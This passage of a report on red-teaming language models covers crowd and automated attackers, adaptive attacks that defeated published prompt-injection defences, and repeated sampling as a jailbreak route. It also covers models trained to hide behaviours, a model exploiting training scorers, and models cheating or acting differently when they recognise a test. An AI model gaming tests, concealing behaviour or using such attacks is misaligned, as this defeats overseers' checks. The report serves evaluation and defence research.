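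The transfer results are a reason for a red team to develop attacks on the most robust model it can get, even if the bank plans to use a weaker one. They are also a reason to be suspicious when a supplier tests a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones.

### People and programs on the same targets

The two competitions don't show whether a program would have done better than the crowd. Nasr and colleagues tested this by running a smaller competition, with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and giving their automated search some of the same tasks. In each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

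That comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them attacked each scenario while the program had a single run, and its results varied a lot between runs. Comparing the program with individuals is fairer, but only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. This comparison is also rough, because people put more effort into some scenarios than others. The program seems to have been about as good as a strong individual but much less successful than the crowd.

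Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, judged automation more favourably. They studied 30 challenges on a platform run by their company, Dreadnode, where 1,674 users had made 214,271 attempts. Users solved a challenge 69.5% of the time when they automated at least some of their attack, compared with 47.6% when they worked entirely by hand.

The gap probably overstates what automation contributed. Users chose their own methods, and those who wrote a program may well have been more skilled or more determined. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, against 8 for manual ones. The researchers also initially classed any session with ten or fewer requests as manual, so someone who lost interest after three tries would count as a failure of the manual method. In more than half of the cases involving automation, the same user had also attacked by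 hand. The study is good evidence that persistence makes success more likely, and a program makes it easy to persist. In one example, an automated session succeeded on its 614th attempt.

When people did succeed by hand, they took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated attacks. But Mulla and colleagues point out that people don't write a program for a challenge they can solve in a minute, so the automated attacks were probably used on harder challenges.

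Automated attackers have since improved. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a language model trained specifically to attack other models. Its developers took scenarios from the prompt-injection competition, removed the human-written attacks and had the model write new ones. Its average success rate was higher than that of any existing method they tested, and it substantially outperformed the human attackers. The paper adds that this does not make it better than people at everything. General-purpose models can do some of this work too. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark of 70 challenges on which the best models solved up to 61% and were over 5,000 times more efficient than people on difficult ones.

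Nasr and colleagues' finding that crowds do better than programs therefore no longer holds in general. But in all these comparisons, somebody had already specified the goal. If the bank wants to know whether any wording will produce a refund promise, it should now start with an automated attacker. The bank still needs people to think of other promises the assistant shouldn't make, such as waiving the interest on a loan.

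### Why crowds repeat themselves

People aren't always good at finding new harms either. If the bank gives strangers an hour and pays them for each failure, many will get the assistant to write something rude and then do it again in different words. Few will spend the hour on account security. This is *clustering*, in which testers with little time repeat whatever harm is easiest to produce. The bank gets a long list of findings but poor coverage, meaning the testers have explored only a small share of the ways the assistant could fail.

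Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) argue in *STAR* that testers in open-ended red-teaming drift towards harms that are familiar or easy to exploit, and that pay schemes rewarding easily identified harms make this worse. They add that testers draw on their own experience, so similar people tend to try similar attacks. Hiring more of them costs more and may only produce more attacks of the same kind.

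In the best-known case, a 2022 study, Anthropic gave crowdworkers open-ended instructions to attack its language models and published the resulting attacks. Weidinger and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, took a sample of those conversations, along with similar samples from the 2023 event at DEF CON and from real conversations that users of a commercial model had flagged as going wrong. They sorted all the sampled conversations by topic into 20 groups.

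Just over half of Anthropic's sample fell into three groups: requests for help with malicious acts, other talk of crime, and creative writing that was often sexually explicit. Only 9 of its 3,767 conversations belonged to the group on passwords and account security, compared with 476 of 3,883 from DEF CON. The DEF CON conversations also had groups of their own, including personal data and questions about how the model was trained. These figures don't establish why the testers chose the topics they did. The crowdworkers may have gone for easy targets, or they may have thought Anthropic wanted to hear about crime.

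The comparison with real users is more worrying. About 30% of the conversations that users flagged were in the advice and recommendations group, which made up 0.5% of Anthropic's sample and 0.4% of DEF CON's. Both crowds tried hard to get models to help criminals but almost ignored the area where users most often reported trouble.

Gray Swan's competitions prevented this kind of clustering by telling participants exactly which harm to produce. Participants could still cluster around a method, as the 63 nearly identical attacks show, but that matters less if the organisers want to know whether the harm is possible. However, this approach can cover only the harms the organisers thought of.

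### Giving testers specific instructions

STAR was DeepMind's attempt to direct a crowd without writing every task by hand. A program filled in a template to produce different instructions for each conversation. The instructions specified which rule to make the model break, how aggressive to be and what kind of user to imitate. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, they also specified a group to target, such as Black women. The tester chose the topic. For the bank, the instructions might be to get another customer's balance out of the assistant, using only gentle pressure, while posing as someone who wants to understand joint accounts.

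In January 2024, 225 testers held 8,360 conversations with a model under these instructions. Two other people rated each conversation and explained their ratings. If the two raters disagreed strongly, a third person read both explanations and gave a further verdict.

The measured effect on coverage was smaller than the paper's abstract suggests. The three largest groups of topics held 56% of the STAR sample, compared with 52% of Anthropic's and 43% of DEF CON's, so STAR's conversations were no more varied overall. The instructions did let DeepMind control where the conversations clustered, and they concentrated on the requested topics of racism, bias about gender and race, and medical questions. STAR covered the advice that real users complained about only slightly better than the other two datasets, at 1.3% of its sample. Because the paper compares datasets from different models and years,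 some of the differences may have nothing to do with the instructions.

The control was useful within the chosen area. Testers spread their attacks fairly evenly across combinations of race and gender, except where DeepMind could not recruit enough matching people. This let the researchers see that the model was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men, though they found no significant difference by race or gender alone. Testers who chose their own targets might not have produced enough conversations about each group to show this.

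Weidinger and colleagues say that the extra detail did not increase costs. They argue that a program that varies the instructions at random lets researchers compare many groups using the same set of conversations. They report 3,236 hours of paid work, split almost equally between attacking and rating, which comes to about 23 minutes per conversation. But they give no equivalent figure for open-ended testing, so the claim is plausible but not measured. They also concede that comparing more combinations can require more conversations.

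A call-centre worker with no experience of red-teaming will probably welcome specific instructions. Weidinger and colleagues expect that such instructions may make it harder for specialists to use their expertise, and suggest giving them to specialists only as a starting point.

### Expertise and background

STAR also tested whether a tester's background matters, and found that it affected how they judged the results. When a conversation targeted a particular group, raters from that group said the model had broken the rule in 45% of cases, compared with 39% for other raters. The difference was clear for hate speech (50% against 41%) but not for stereotypes. Members of a group were more likely to object when the model alluded to them or repeated a supposedly flattering stereotype.

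Testers who targeted their own group got the model to break the assigned rule in 26% of conversations, compared with 29% for testers who targeted another group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An organiser who can recruit only a few people from an affected group would therefore do better to have them judge the answers than write the attacks.

For other subjects, testers need professional knowledge. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI's staff usually pick the first areas to test, because they know what the new model can do. They try to state what the risk is, who might cause it and who would suffer. They then look for outside testers who know about those areas, and the testers can add more areas. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to natural science, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For the image generator DALL-E 3, misleading and biased pictures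 mattered more. Depending on the model, OpenAI may also consider testers' ages, languages and countries.

OpenAI often lets testers explore freely when it is looking for unknown risks, and gives them set topics and threat models when it wants to examine a known risk. The software it provides also influences what they find. Testers who can connect their own programs to the model can run many attempts, while those who use the finished product get closer to a customer's experience. OpenAI sometimes gives testers an interface that shows several answers side by side. It usually asks them to record each finding in a set format, with the full exchange and a severity rating.

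OpenAI then uses programs to extend the experts' work. When outsiders found gaps in DALL-E 3's protections, the company had GPT-4 write many more requests like theirs and turned the results into an automated test it could repeat on later versions. This division of labour is sensible because experts are good at recognising new problems but expensive to use for repeated checks.

Ahmad and colleagues describe several drawbacks of external red-teaming. It takes a lot of time and money, and some testers have to read disturbing material. Testers with research or business interests get to see a model before their rivals do. As models become more knowledgeable, fewer people will be able to tell whether an answer about, say, virology is dangerous. The paper also says that outside testers make the results more trustworthy by reducing conflicts of interest. This is true only up to a point, because OpenAI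 still chooses the testers, the version they attack and how much of the result to publish.

Even very large companies lack some of the expertise they need. When Microsoft announced its External Red Team Alliance in July 2026, it said that many of the most serious failures require specialist, linguistic or regional knowledge that no internal team can fully replicate. *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026) reports that 18 university research groups are taking part. Tseng's university received an unrestricted $25,000 for her research. That helps a laboratory but would not pay for many months of expert testing.

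### How long testers get

Every kind of attacker finds more failures with more time. In the prompt-injection competition, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts and showed no sign of levelling off. If the organisers had stopped after a week, they would have found fewer failures.

Outside evaluators often get about a week with a new model before its release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the testing periods that companies and testers had made public up to April 2026. An AI model compiled the list and miclchen checked only parts of it, so individual entries could be wrong. The table shows a selection. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, SecureBio specialises in biological risks, and Apollo Research looks for signs that models deceive or scheme.

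| Model | Release | Outside testers | Recorded time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | OpenAI's external red team | About two and a half months before release |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
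| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These figures don't establish a trend, because the testers were doing different jobs and many companies disclose nothing. A team can also do more in a week if it only needs to run tests it has already prepared. But most of the periods are well short of the 20 business days that are appropriate in most cases under the EU's code of practice. They are especially short for experts who need to learn how a model behaves before they can decide how to attack it.

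Apollo Research ran into this problem with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave it one version of the model on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and released the model on 5 February. Apollo has indicated that it had less time for testing than those dates suggest. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and decided not to give a formal assessment.

Other outsiders did test the model, including UK AISI in three working days and CAISI in one week. Apollo could have run whatever tests it had ready and published the results. But if those tests had found nothing, many readers would have taken that as evidence that the model was safe, even though Apollo did not think it had done enough work to judge.

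## What it shows when a red team finds nothing

If a red team spends a week trying to get the bank's assistant to promise a refund and fails, it has shown only that its own attempts didn't work, whereas a single success would have shown that the assistant can make such a promise. Another team, or the same team with a second week, might have succeeded. CSET therefore advises treating red-team results as a snapshot of what can happen under specific conditions.

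A clean result can leave readers unsure what to make of it even when the developer reports it accurately. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the company has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". How reassuring this is depends on how likely Anthropic was to find such a jailbreak if one existed. That probability is easy to calculate for a simple test on a random sample of requests, but it has to be measured for a team of skilled attackers.

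### How much a clean sample rules out

Suppose the bank draws 300 refund requests at random from its records and puts each to the assistant once, and the assistant makes no promises. If the assistant fails by making one in a share *p* of such requests, the chance of no failures in *n* independent requests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a failure rate of 1% and 300 requests, that is 0.99^300, or about 5%. A higher failure rate would make this result even less likely, so statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound on the rate.

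For other sample sizes, the bank can set (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*. Once *n* is above 30 or so, the answer is close to 3/*n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three. After 300 attempts without a failure, the upper bound is still about 1%, and an assistant that failed at that rate would make 10,000 unwanted promises in a million similar requests.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to published safety benchmarks. The widely used AdvBench has 520 prompts, so a model that answers all of them safely could still have a failure rate of 0.57%, or one in 174. The largest of the paper's eight benchmarks has 2,100 prompts. The table shows how often a model with a given true failure rate would complete a test without a failure.

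| True failure rate | Passes 520 attempts | Passes 2,100 attempts | Passes 10,000 attempts | Attempts needed to cut the chance of passing to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Almost never | Almost never | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | Almost never | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 299,572 |

The bank can therefore rule out common failures with a few hundred attempts, but it learns almost nothing about rare ones. For harms that are very rare and catastrophic, Kaur thinks developers should stop building larger benchmarks and find another kind of evidence. That seems right for a fixed list of prompts, since few developers would pay for 300,000 prompts in every category of harm and have the answers judged reliably.

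A single failure can be good news when the question is how often failures happen. Suppose the bank wants to know whether the assistant gives way to 1% of requests or only 0.5%. In 520 attempts, it should expect about five failures at the higher rate and two or three at the lower one. Seeing only one failure multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about seven, compared with about 14 for seeing no failures. But that one failure still proves that the assistant can promise a refund, and no number of attempts without a failure could disprove that.

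The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, but in many test sets, testers write a few prompts and then reword them. If the bank's 300 requests were 12 arguments in 25 wordings each, an assistant that resisted one wording would probably resist the other 24. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of wordings per argument and *ρ* measures how closely their results agree. With 25 wordings and a modest *ρ* of 0.1, the bank's 300 attempts give about as much information as 88 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to roughly 3.4%.

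Readers can seldom make these corrections themselves. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and attempts. None of the documents gave enough information to tell how far the attempts depended on each other.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A count of failures doesn't show how likely the assistant was to comply with each request it refused. A refusal looks the same whether that chance was one in 50 or one in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures the chance for each request and uses it to predict failures that a small test would miss.

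They do this either by sampling many answers to the same request or, with less computation, by measuring the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer. They then look at the requests with the highest chances of failure. The highest chance of failure tends to rise as a tester tries more requests, and the researchers found that it rises in a fairly regular way. If *Q*(*n*) is the chance of failure that only one request in *n* exceeds, then −log *Q*(*n*) shrinks roughly as a power of *n*. The tester can fit that curve to a small sample and extend it to a much larger number of requests.

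Invented figures for the bank illustrate the method. One request in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million (10^−6) chance of producing a promise, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 (10^−4) chance. The size of the exponent therefore falls by a third, from 6 to 4, when the requests are ten times rarer. If the pattern continues, it will fall to about 2.7 for one request in 10,000 and 1.8 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 requests would then have about a one-in-60 chance of producing a promise. Yet if the bank had put 1,000 requests to the assistant once each, it would almost certainly have seen no failures.

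Jones and colleagues had a language model write many requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, then tested the method on them. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the forecast for the single worst request was that close 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release a model that isn't ready.

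A forecast that is off by a factor of ten could mean ten unwanted promises a month instead of one, but it is still far more informative than a count of zero. The method fits its curve to only the ten highest probabilities in the sample, so a few unusual requests can skew the forecast. Most of the experiments measured the probability of a set answer or a telltale word, not whether the model's own answers would help anyone.

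A forecast also doesn't show what the failure will look like, which the developer needs to know to fix it. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways of producing realistic examples of a model's rare behaviours. None of the earlier training methods it tested did better than a simple baseline: sampling from the model until it shows the behaviour, then training a copy on those examples. The baseline works only if the behaviour turns up often enough to collect some examples, so the rarest failures will take the most sampling to study.

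### Attackers choose their requests

Both the rule of three and the forecasts assume that future requests will resemble the ones in the test. That is reasonable for customers who want a fee refunded, but not for attackers, who look for requests that work and reuse them. If only one wording in ten million produces a promise, a random sample will probably miss it, but an attacker who finds it can succeed every time. The bank's 1% bound would still be correct for ordinary customers, but it would not limit the attacker's success rate.

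Published benchmarks may not represent ordinary customers well either. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. By two measures, the benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to each other as to the real messages. Benchmark designers may not mind, since they want to imitate attackers. But Kaur could not check whether the prompts resemble real attacks, because no large public collection of real attacks exists.

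Nasr and colleagues retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of them, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The original tests had generally used a fixed set of known attacks or an automated attacker that nobody had adapted to the defence. The researchers instead used *adaptive attacks*, which the attacker revises based on how the target and its safeguards respond. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The table gives some examples.

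| How the defence works | Example | Success rate of fixed attacks | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks out trusted text, or repeats the user's request | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Trains the model on examples of attacks | MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| Uses a second model to filter out attacks | PIGuard, the most resistant of four filters | Not given | 71% |
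| Runs the task twice and compares the agent's actions | MELON | Not given | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how the defence works |

The early results may have been accurate for the attacks they covered, but they were misleading about what an attacker could do, because the designers had built some of the defences using examples of known attacks and then tested them on similar ones. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, human participants also broke the defences, producing 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching.

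The retest doesn't show that the defences are useless. The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. When they attacked the filters, their program had access to the filter's confidence that it had spotted an attack, which many real attackers would not have. They accept that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers, and the bank might be content with that for late fees. They tested the defences on different tasks, so the table cannot show which one is best.

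They advise anyone proposing a defence to try as hard as possible to break it, and to publish it in a form that other people can easily attack. Even then, a defence that survived in 2025 needs testing again, because automated attackers have improved so much since.

### Estimating what two teams missed

Most red teams find something, and the bank will want to know how much they missed. It can get a rough answer by having two teams search separately and counting how many of their findings match. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by tagging the fish in one catch, putting them back and seeing how many fish in the next catch have tags. Software engineers have long used the method to estimate how many defects an inspection has missed, treating each inspector's list as a catch.

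Suppose the first team finds 40 faults in the assistant and the second finds 30, including 12 that the first team also found. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 40 faults, or 30%. If its 30 faults are also 30% of all the faults, the total is 100. In general, the estimated total is the first team's count times the second team's count, divided by the overlap, here 40 × 30 / 12. Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different faults, so about 42 remain unfound.

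The estimate depends heavily on the overlap. It would have been 133 if the teams had shared nine faults instead of 12, and 80 if they had shared 15. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes a common variant of the formula that adds one to each count and then subtracts one from the result. It gives about 97 here. The variant helps with small samples but doesn't address the method's main weakness, which is that some faults are much easier to find than others.

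If 12 of the faults each team found in the bank's assistant were easy ones, such as getting it to be rude, and nine of these were on both lists, the formula gives 12 × 12 / 9 = 16 easy faults in total. That leaves 28 hard faults on the first list and 18 on the second, with three in common, so the estimate for hard faults is 28 × 18 / 3 = 168. The estimated total rises from 100 to 184, and the estimated number still unfound rises from 42 to 126. Because both teams found many of the same easy faults, their lists overlapped more than they would have if every fault were equally hard to find, which made the search look more complete than it was.

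Red teams are especially prone to this error because, as STAR observes, testers tend to cluster around familiar harms. Splitting the faults by difficulty, as in the example, helps only if the bank can tell the easy faults from the hard ones. It also can't reveal a kind of fault that neither team could find. If both teams had worked only in English, the estimate would leave out failures that occur only in Welsh.

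The estimate can also be too high. If one team concentrates on the chat window and the other on uploaded documents, they will share few findings however thorough they are. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* describes an earlier experiment with this problem. The experiment searched for links between mathematical results by label and by name, and only 21.4% of the links found by label were also found by name. Authors usually need only one of the two, so the small overlap partly reflected writing style and made the estimated total too large. A similar error occurs in red-teaming when two testers describe the same fault so differently that nobody matches their reports.

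To use the method, the bank should give both teams the same task, keep them apart until they have finished and record which faults each team found. Totals are not enough, because the method needs the number of faults that each team found alone and the number that both found, as *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) points out. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) uses the method to estimate how many of an AI agent's actions are missing from incomplete logs, though so far only with synthetic data. For red-teaming, the estimate is most useful as a warning. If two capable teams with the same task find few of the same faults, the bank should assume that a third team would find many more.

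### Planting faults to test the testers

Planting faults is a more direct way to measure how good a team is at finding them. The bank could give the team a copy of the assistant with ten deliberate faults, such as an instruction to promise a refund to anyone who mentions a bereavement, without saying what they are. If the team finds seven, its detection rate is about 70%. If the same team then finds nothing in the real assistant, it would have had a 30% chance of missing one real fault of similar difficulty, but only about a 3% chance of missing all of three such faults. If the team had missed all ten planted faults, finding nothing in the real assistant would be very little evidence that it had no faults.

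Planting faults also avoids a problem with counting attempts. If a specialist sends the assistant 300 messages, revising each one based on the last reply, the attempts aren't independent. Kaur counts the whole campaign as a single trial, so the rule of three doesn't apply to the messages within it. The paper weighs a failed campaign by comparing how often the team would break an unsafe system with how often it would break an acceptably safe one. If those figures are 90% and 10%, one failed campaign cuts the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. To learn as much from a fixed list of prompts, the bank might need about 4,400 of them if it were trying to tell whether the assistant fails once in 1,000 requests or once in 2,000.

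A failed campaign is weaker evidence of safety when the team can break almost any system. If the team would also break 85% of acceptably safe systems, its failure cuts the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of only 1.5, because it was nearly as unlikely to fail against a safe system as against an unsafe one. These percentages are illustrative. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build models with known dangerous abilities, which could be used to measure real teams' success rates, but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them.

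Anthropic tried something similar in 2025, when it trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the objective was. The model had learned to exploit errors in the automated scoring systems that developers use in training. Three teams had access to the model's internals and its training data, and all three worked out the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed. The result suggests that deep access helps a great deal, but with only one team lacking it, the effect of access can't be separated from that team's skill or luck. The exercise also tested only one planted objective.

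Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) have since repeated the idea on a larger scale in *AuditBench*, with an AI agent as the investigator. They trained 56 versions of an open-weight model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked. The agent questioned each model, then made ten guesses about what was wrong, and the researchers counted the run as a success if any guess was right. They ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

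With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool, which used another model to write a wide range of openings for the target to continue, raised that to 58.0%. Tools for examining the target's internals helped with some targets but did worse overall than the best external tools. One internal tool, which tried to push the target towards honesty, reduced the success rate to 22.3%. Sometimes a tool turned up relevant evidence, but the agent failed to use it or couldn't tell it from noise. These results are consistent with the 2025 exercise, because human experts may make better use of deep access and the AuditBench agent didn't have the training data.

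The success rate also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from documents describing it were the easiest to investigate, and the best tool's success rate with them was between 83% and 87%. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger training against confessing. A bank that plants only crude faults could therefore greatly overestimate its testers. The agent in AuditBench also knew that every model had something wrong with it, an advantage a real red team never has. But it ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively small model, and a stronger one might do better.

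Detection rates also varied between behaviours. With the chat interface alone, the agent identified a model's hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but its habit of deferring to users in only 17. When the researchers added summaries of conversations from an automated auditing tool called Petri, the agent identified the deference in 41 runs and the concern for animal welfare in 37. A single detection rate for a team can hide such differences, so the bank should plant the kinds of fault it most wants to rule out and report the results for each kind separately.

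Even a red team with a good record of finding planted faults may miss faults in a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment in which the closely related Fable 5.2 cheated on a task in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a test of behaviour. Models don't always behave better in tests, though. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models studied did worse in safety evaluations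 than in comparable real use.

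## Attack success rates and when they can be compared

Developers often summarize the failures a red team finds as an attack success rate, which buyers use to compare models. But the same model can have very different rates. In Gray Swan's prompt-injection competition, attackers succeeded in 0.5% of their attempts against Claude Opus 4.5. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers on a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against the same model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. These figures could all be accurate because they measure different things.

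Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft have worked out when a difference between two attack success rates supports a conclusion about which model is safer or which attack works better. Their main example is jailbreaking, but most of their reasoning applies to any test that produces a success rate.

### What a rate estimates

Suppose the bank is choosing between two suppliers' models. It gives both models the same 200 refund requests, and model A promises a refund 16 times and model B 8 times. The rates, 8% and 4%, describe those 200 requests exactly. But the bank cares about the customers who will use the assistant next year, so it is using each rate to estimate something it cannot observe, such as the share of all future refund requests that would produce a promise. Statisticians call the quantity being estimated the *estimand*.

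Chouldechova and colleagues compare attack success rates to survival rates in a medical trial. If 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the old one, doctors can conclude that the new treatment is better, provided both figures cover the same period. They would not compare two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on the other, however many patients took part. Researchers often make a very similar mistake when they compare attack success rates.

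A comparison of two attack success rates is sound only if it makes sense to compare their estimands (the quantities they are meant to estimate) and each rate measures its own estimand accurately. The paper calls these conditions *conceptual coherence* and *measurement validity*.

To define an estimand precisely, Chouldechova and colleagues use a *probabilistic threat model*. An ordinary threat model describes the attacker. This one also specifies how often each attack goal comes up and exactly what counts as success. It has three parts, and a test can only approximate the first two:

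| Part | What it specifies | For the bank | What the test uses instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success criterion | Whether a given reply to a given request is a failure | A reasonable customer would read the reply as a promise | The judge |
| Distribution of goals | What attackers ask for, and how often | Refund requests in the proportions customers send them | The 200 requests |
| Conditions | The attacker's knowledge, resources and limits | One customer with a chat window and one evening | The rules the testers follow |

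What an attack success rate measures also depends on how testers combine several attempts at the same goal into one verdict. The rate usually counts goals achieved rather than successful attempts, so testers can raise it by allowing more attempts per goal.

A precise definition of failure can still be useless for measuring safety. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of counting any reply that contains the word "hibiscus" as a failure, which a program could measure perfectly.

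They apply these conditions only when someone uses attack success rates to argue that one model is safer than another or that a fix has worked. A team that wants to show that a failure is possible doesn't need comparable numbers. They also say that some red-teaming shouldn't produce measurements at all.

Kaur objects that this diagnosis is only qualitative, because it doesn't show how much evidence is missing or when more data would help. The criticism is fair for sample size. In the bank's test, the difference between 16 promises and eight could easily be luck, and more requests would show whether it was. But Chouldechova and colleagues also quantify the effects of repeated attempts and errors by the judge, which a larger sample doesn't fix.

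### One attempt or 392

Their main case comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, who compared two ways of jailbreaking Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. Huang and colleagues' method, generation exploitation, left the request unchanged and varied the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words. The other method, GCG, used the model's internal calculations to search for text to add to the request. Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

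The researchers counted success differently for the two rates. For GCG, they ran 500 steps of the search on each request and then generated one answer. For their own method, they tried 49 settings and sampled eight answers with each, for a total of 392 answers per request. A scoring program picked the most promising answer, and a judge decided whether it was harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found that judging only that answer gave only slightly lower rates than judging every answer, so the 0.89 is roughly the share of requests for which at least one of 392 answers succeeded.

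The effect of the extra answers is easy to calculate. As in the calculation behind the rule of three, *K* independent answers that each succeed with probability *p* will all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

A method that works once in a hundred attempts (*p* = 0.01) would score 0.01 if the testers counted a single answer, but 1 − 0.99^392, or about 0.98, if they counted any success among 392 (*K* = 392). Generation exploitation may still be the better method, but comparing 0.89 with 0.31 is not enough to establish that. A fairer test would also have given GCG 392 attempts, using the versions of the request it produced during its 500 steps.

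Chouldechova and colleagues then checked whether the settings mattered at all. They put 100 requests to the same model and sampled 49 answers with each setting. The success rate for a single answer stayed at about 0.2 except when the randomness was very high, while the chance of at least one success in 49 rose as the randomness increased. More randomness made many requests less likely to work on any one attempt, but it also gave some hopeless requests a small chance. Over 49 attempts, a chance of 2% becomes 63%. (A smaller version of the model did become more vulnerable on single attempts as the randomness increased, so the settings weren't always irrelevant.)

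An attacker who only repeats a plain request can succeed almost as often as one who uses a strong jailbreak method. In 2024, Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods and counted a success if any of about 50 attempts worked, but for their baseline they made each plain request only once. Chouldechova and colleagues put the same 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with the randomness turned up. At least one answer succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on that model, and most of the others had scored below 60%.

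The two teams used different judges, so these figures aren't strictly comparable either. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the 83% doesn't show how current models would do. But the result does set a minimum standard for new attack methods, which should clearly beat repeating the request the same number of times.

As well as allowing different numbers of attempts, researchers differ in whether they report the success rate of the best single wording or of several wordings combined. Suppose the bank's testers have ten wordings, and each one works on a different 5% of refund requests. The best single wording has a success rate of 5%, but an attacker who can try all ten has a rate of 50%. Researchers have called both rates "Top-1". They also differ in whether they test a wording on the requests they used to develop it or on new ones, which are usually harder.

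Readers often can't tell which attack success rate a paper reports. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers frequently define their rates ambiguously and that the published code leaves out the calculation. Nobody can resolve the ambiguity afterwards unless the researchers kept a detailed record of individual attempts.

Knowing the number of attempts isn't enough to convert one rate into another, because the formula is accurate for a set of goals only if *p* is the same for every goal. If Claude Opus 4.5's 4.7% chance of failing on one attempt had applied equally to every goal, the rate would have been 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The benchmark recorded 33.6% and 63%, because attackers quickly achieved the easy goals and then got stuck on the hard ones.

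This could leave the bank unable to choose between its suppliers. Suppose one reports a rate of 3% for a single attempt and the other 12% within ten attempts. If every request were equally likely to work, the second model's single-attempt rate would be about 1.3%, making it the safer of the two. But if 12% of requests always worked and the rest never did, its single-attempt rate would also be 12%. The bank needs to ask the second supplier for its single-attempt rate.

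### How developers report attempts

Some developers now publish rates for several attempt budgets, but they don't all test the same things. VentureBeat compared what four companies had published about prompt injection by mid-2026:

| Developer | What it tested | Attempt budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.8) | Agents that use tools, write code, operate a computer or browse the web | 1, 10 and 100 on one benchmark; 1 and 200 for coding and computer use |
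| OpenAI (GPT-5.5) | Known attacks through connectors, which link the model to other services | A single score |
| Google (Gemini 3 series) | No published test | None |
| Meta (Llama) | 97 tasks from a public benchmark called AgentDojo | No breakdown by number of attempts |

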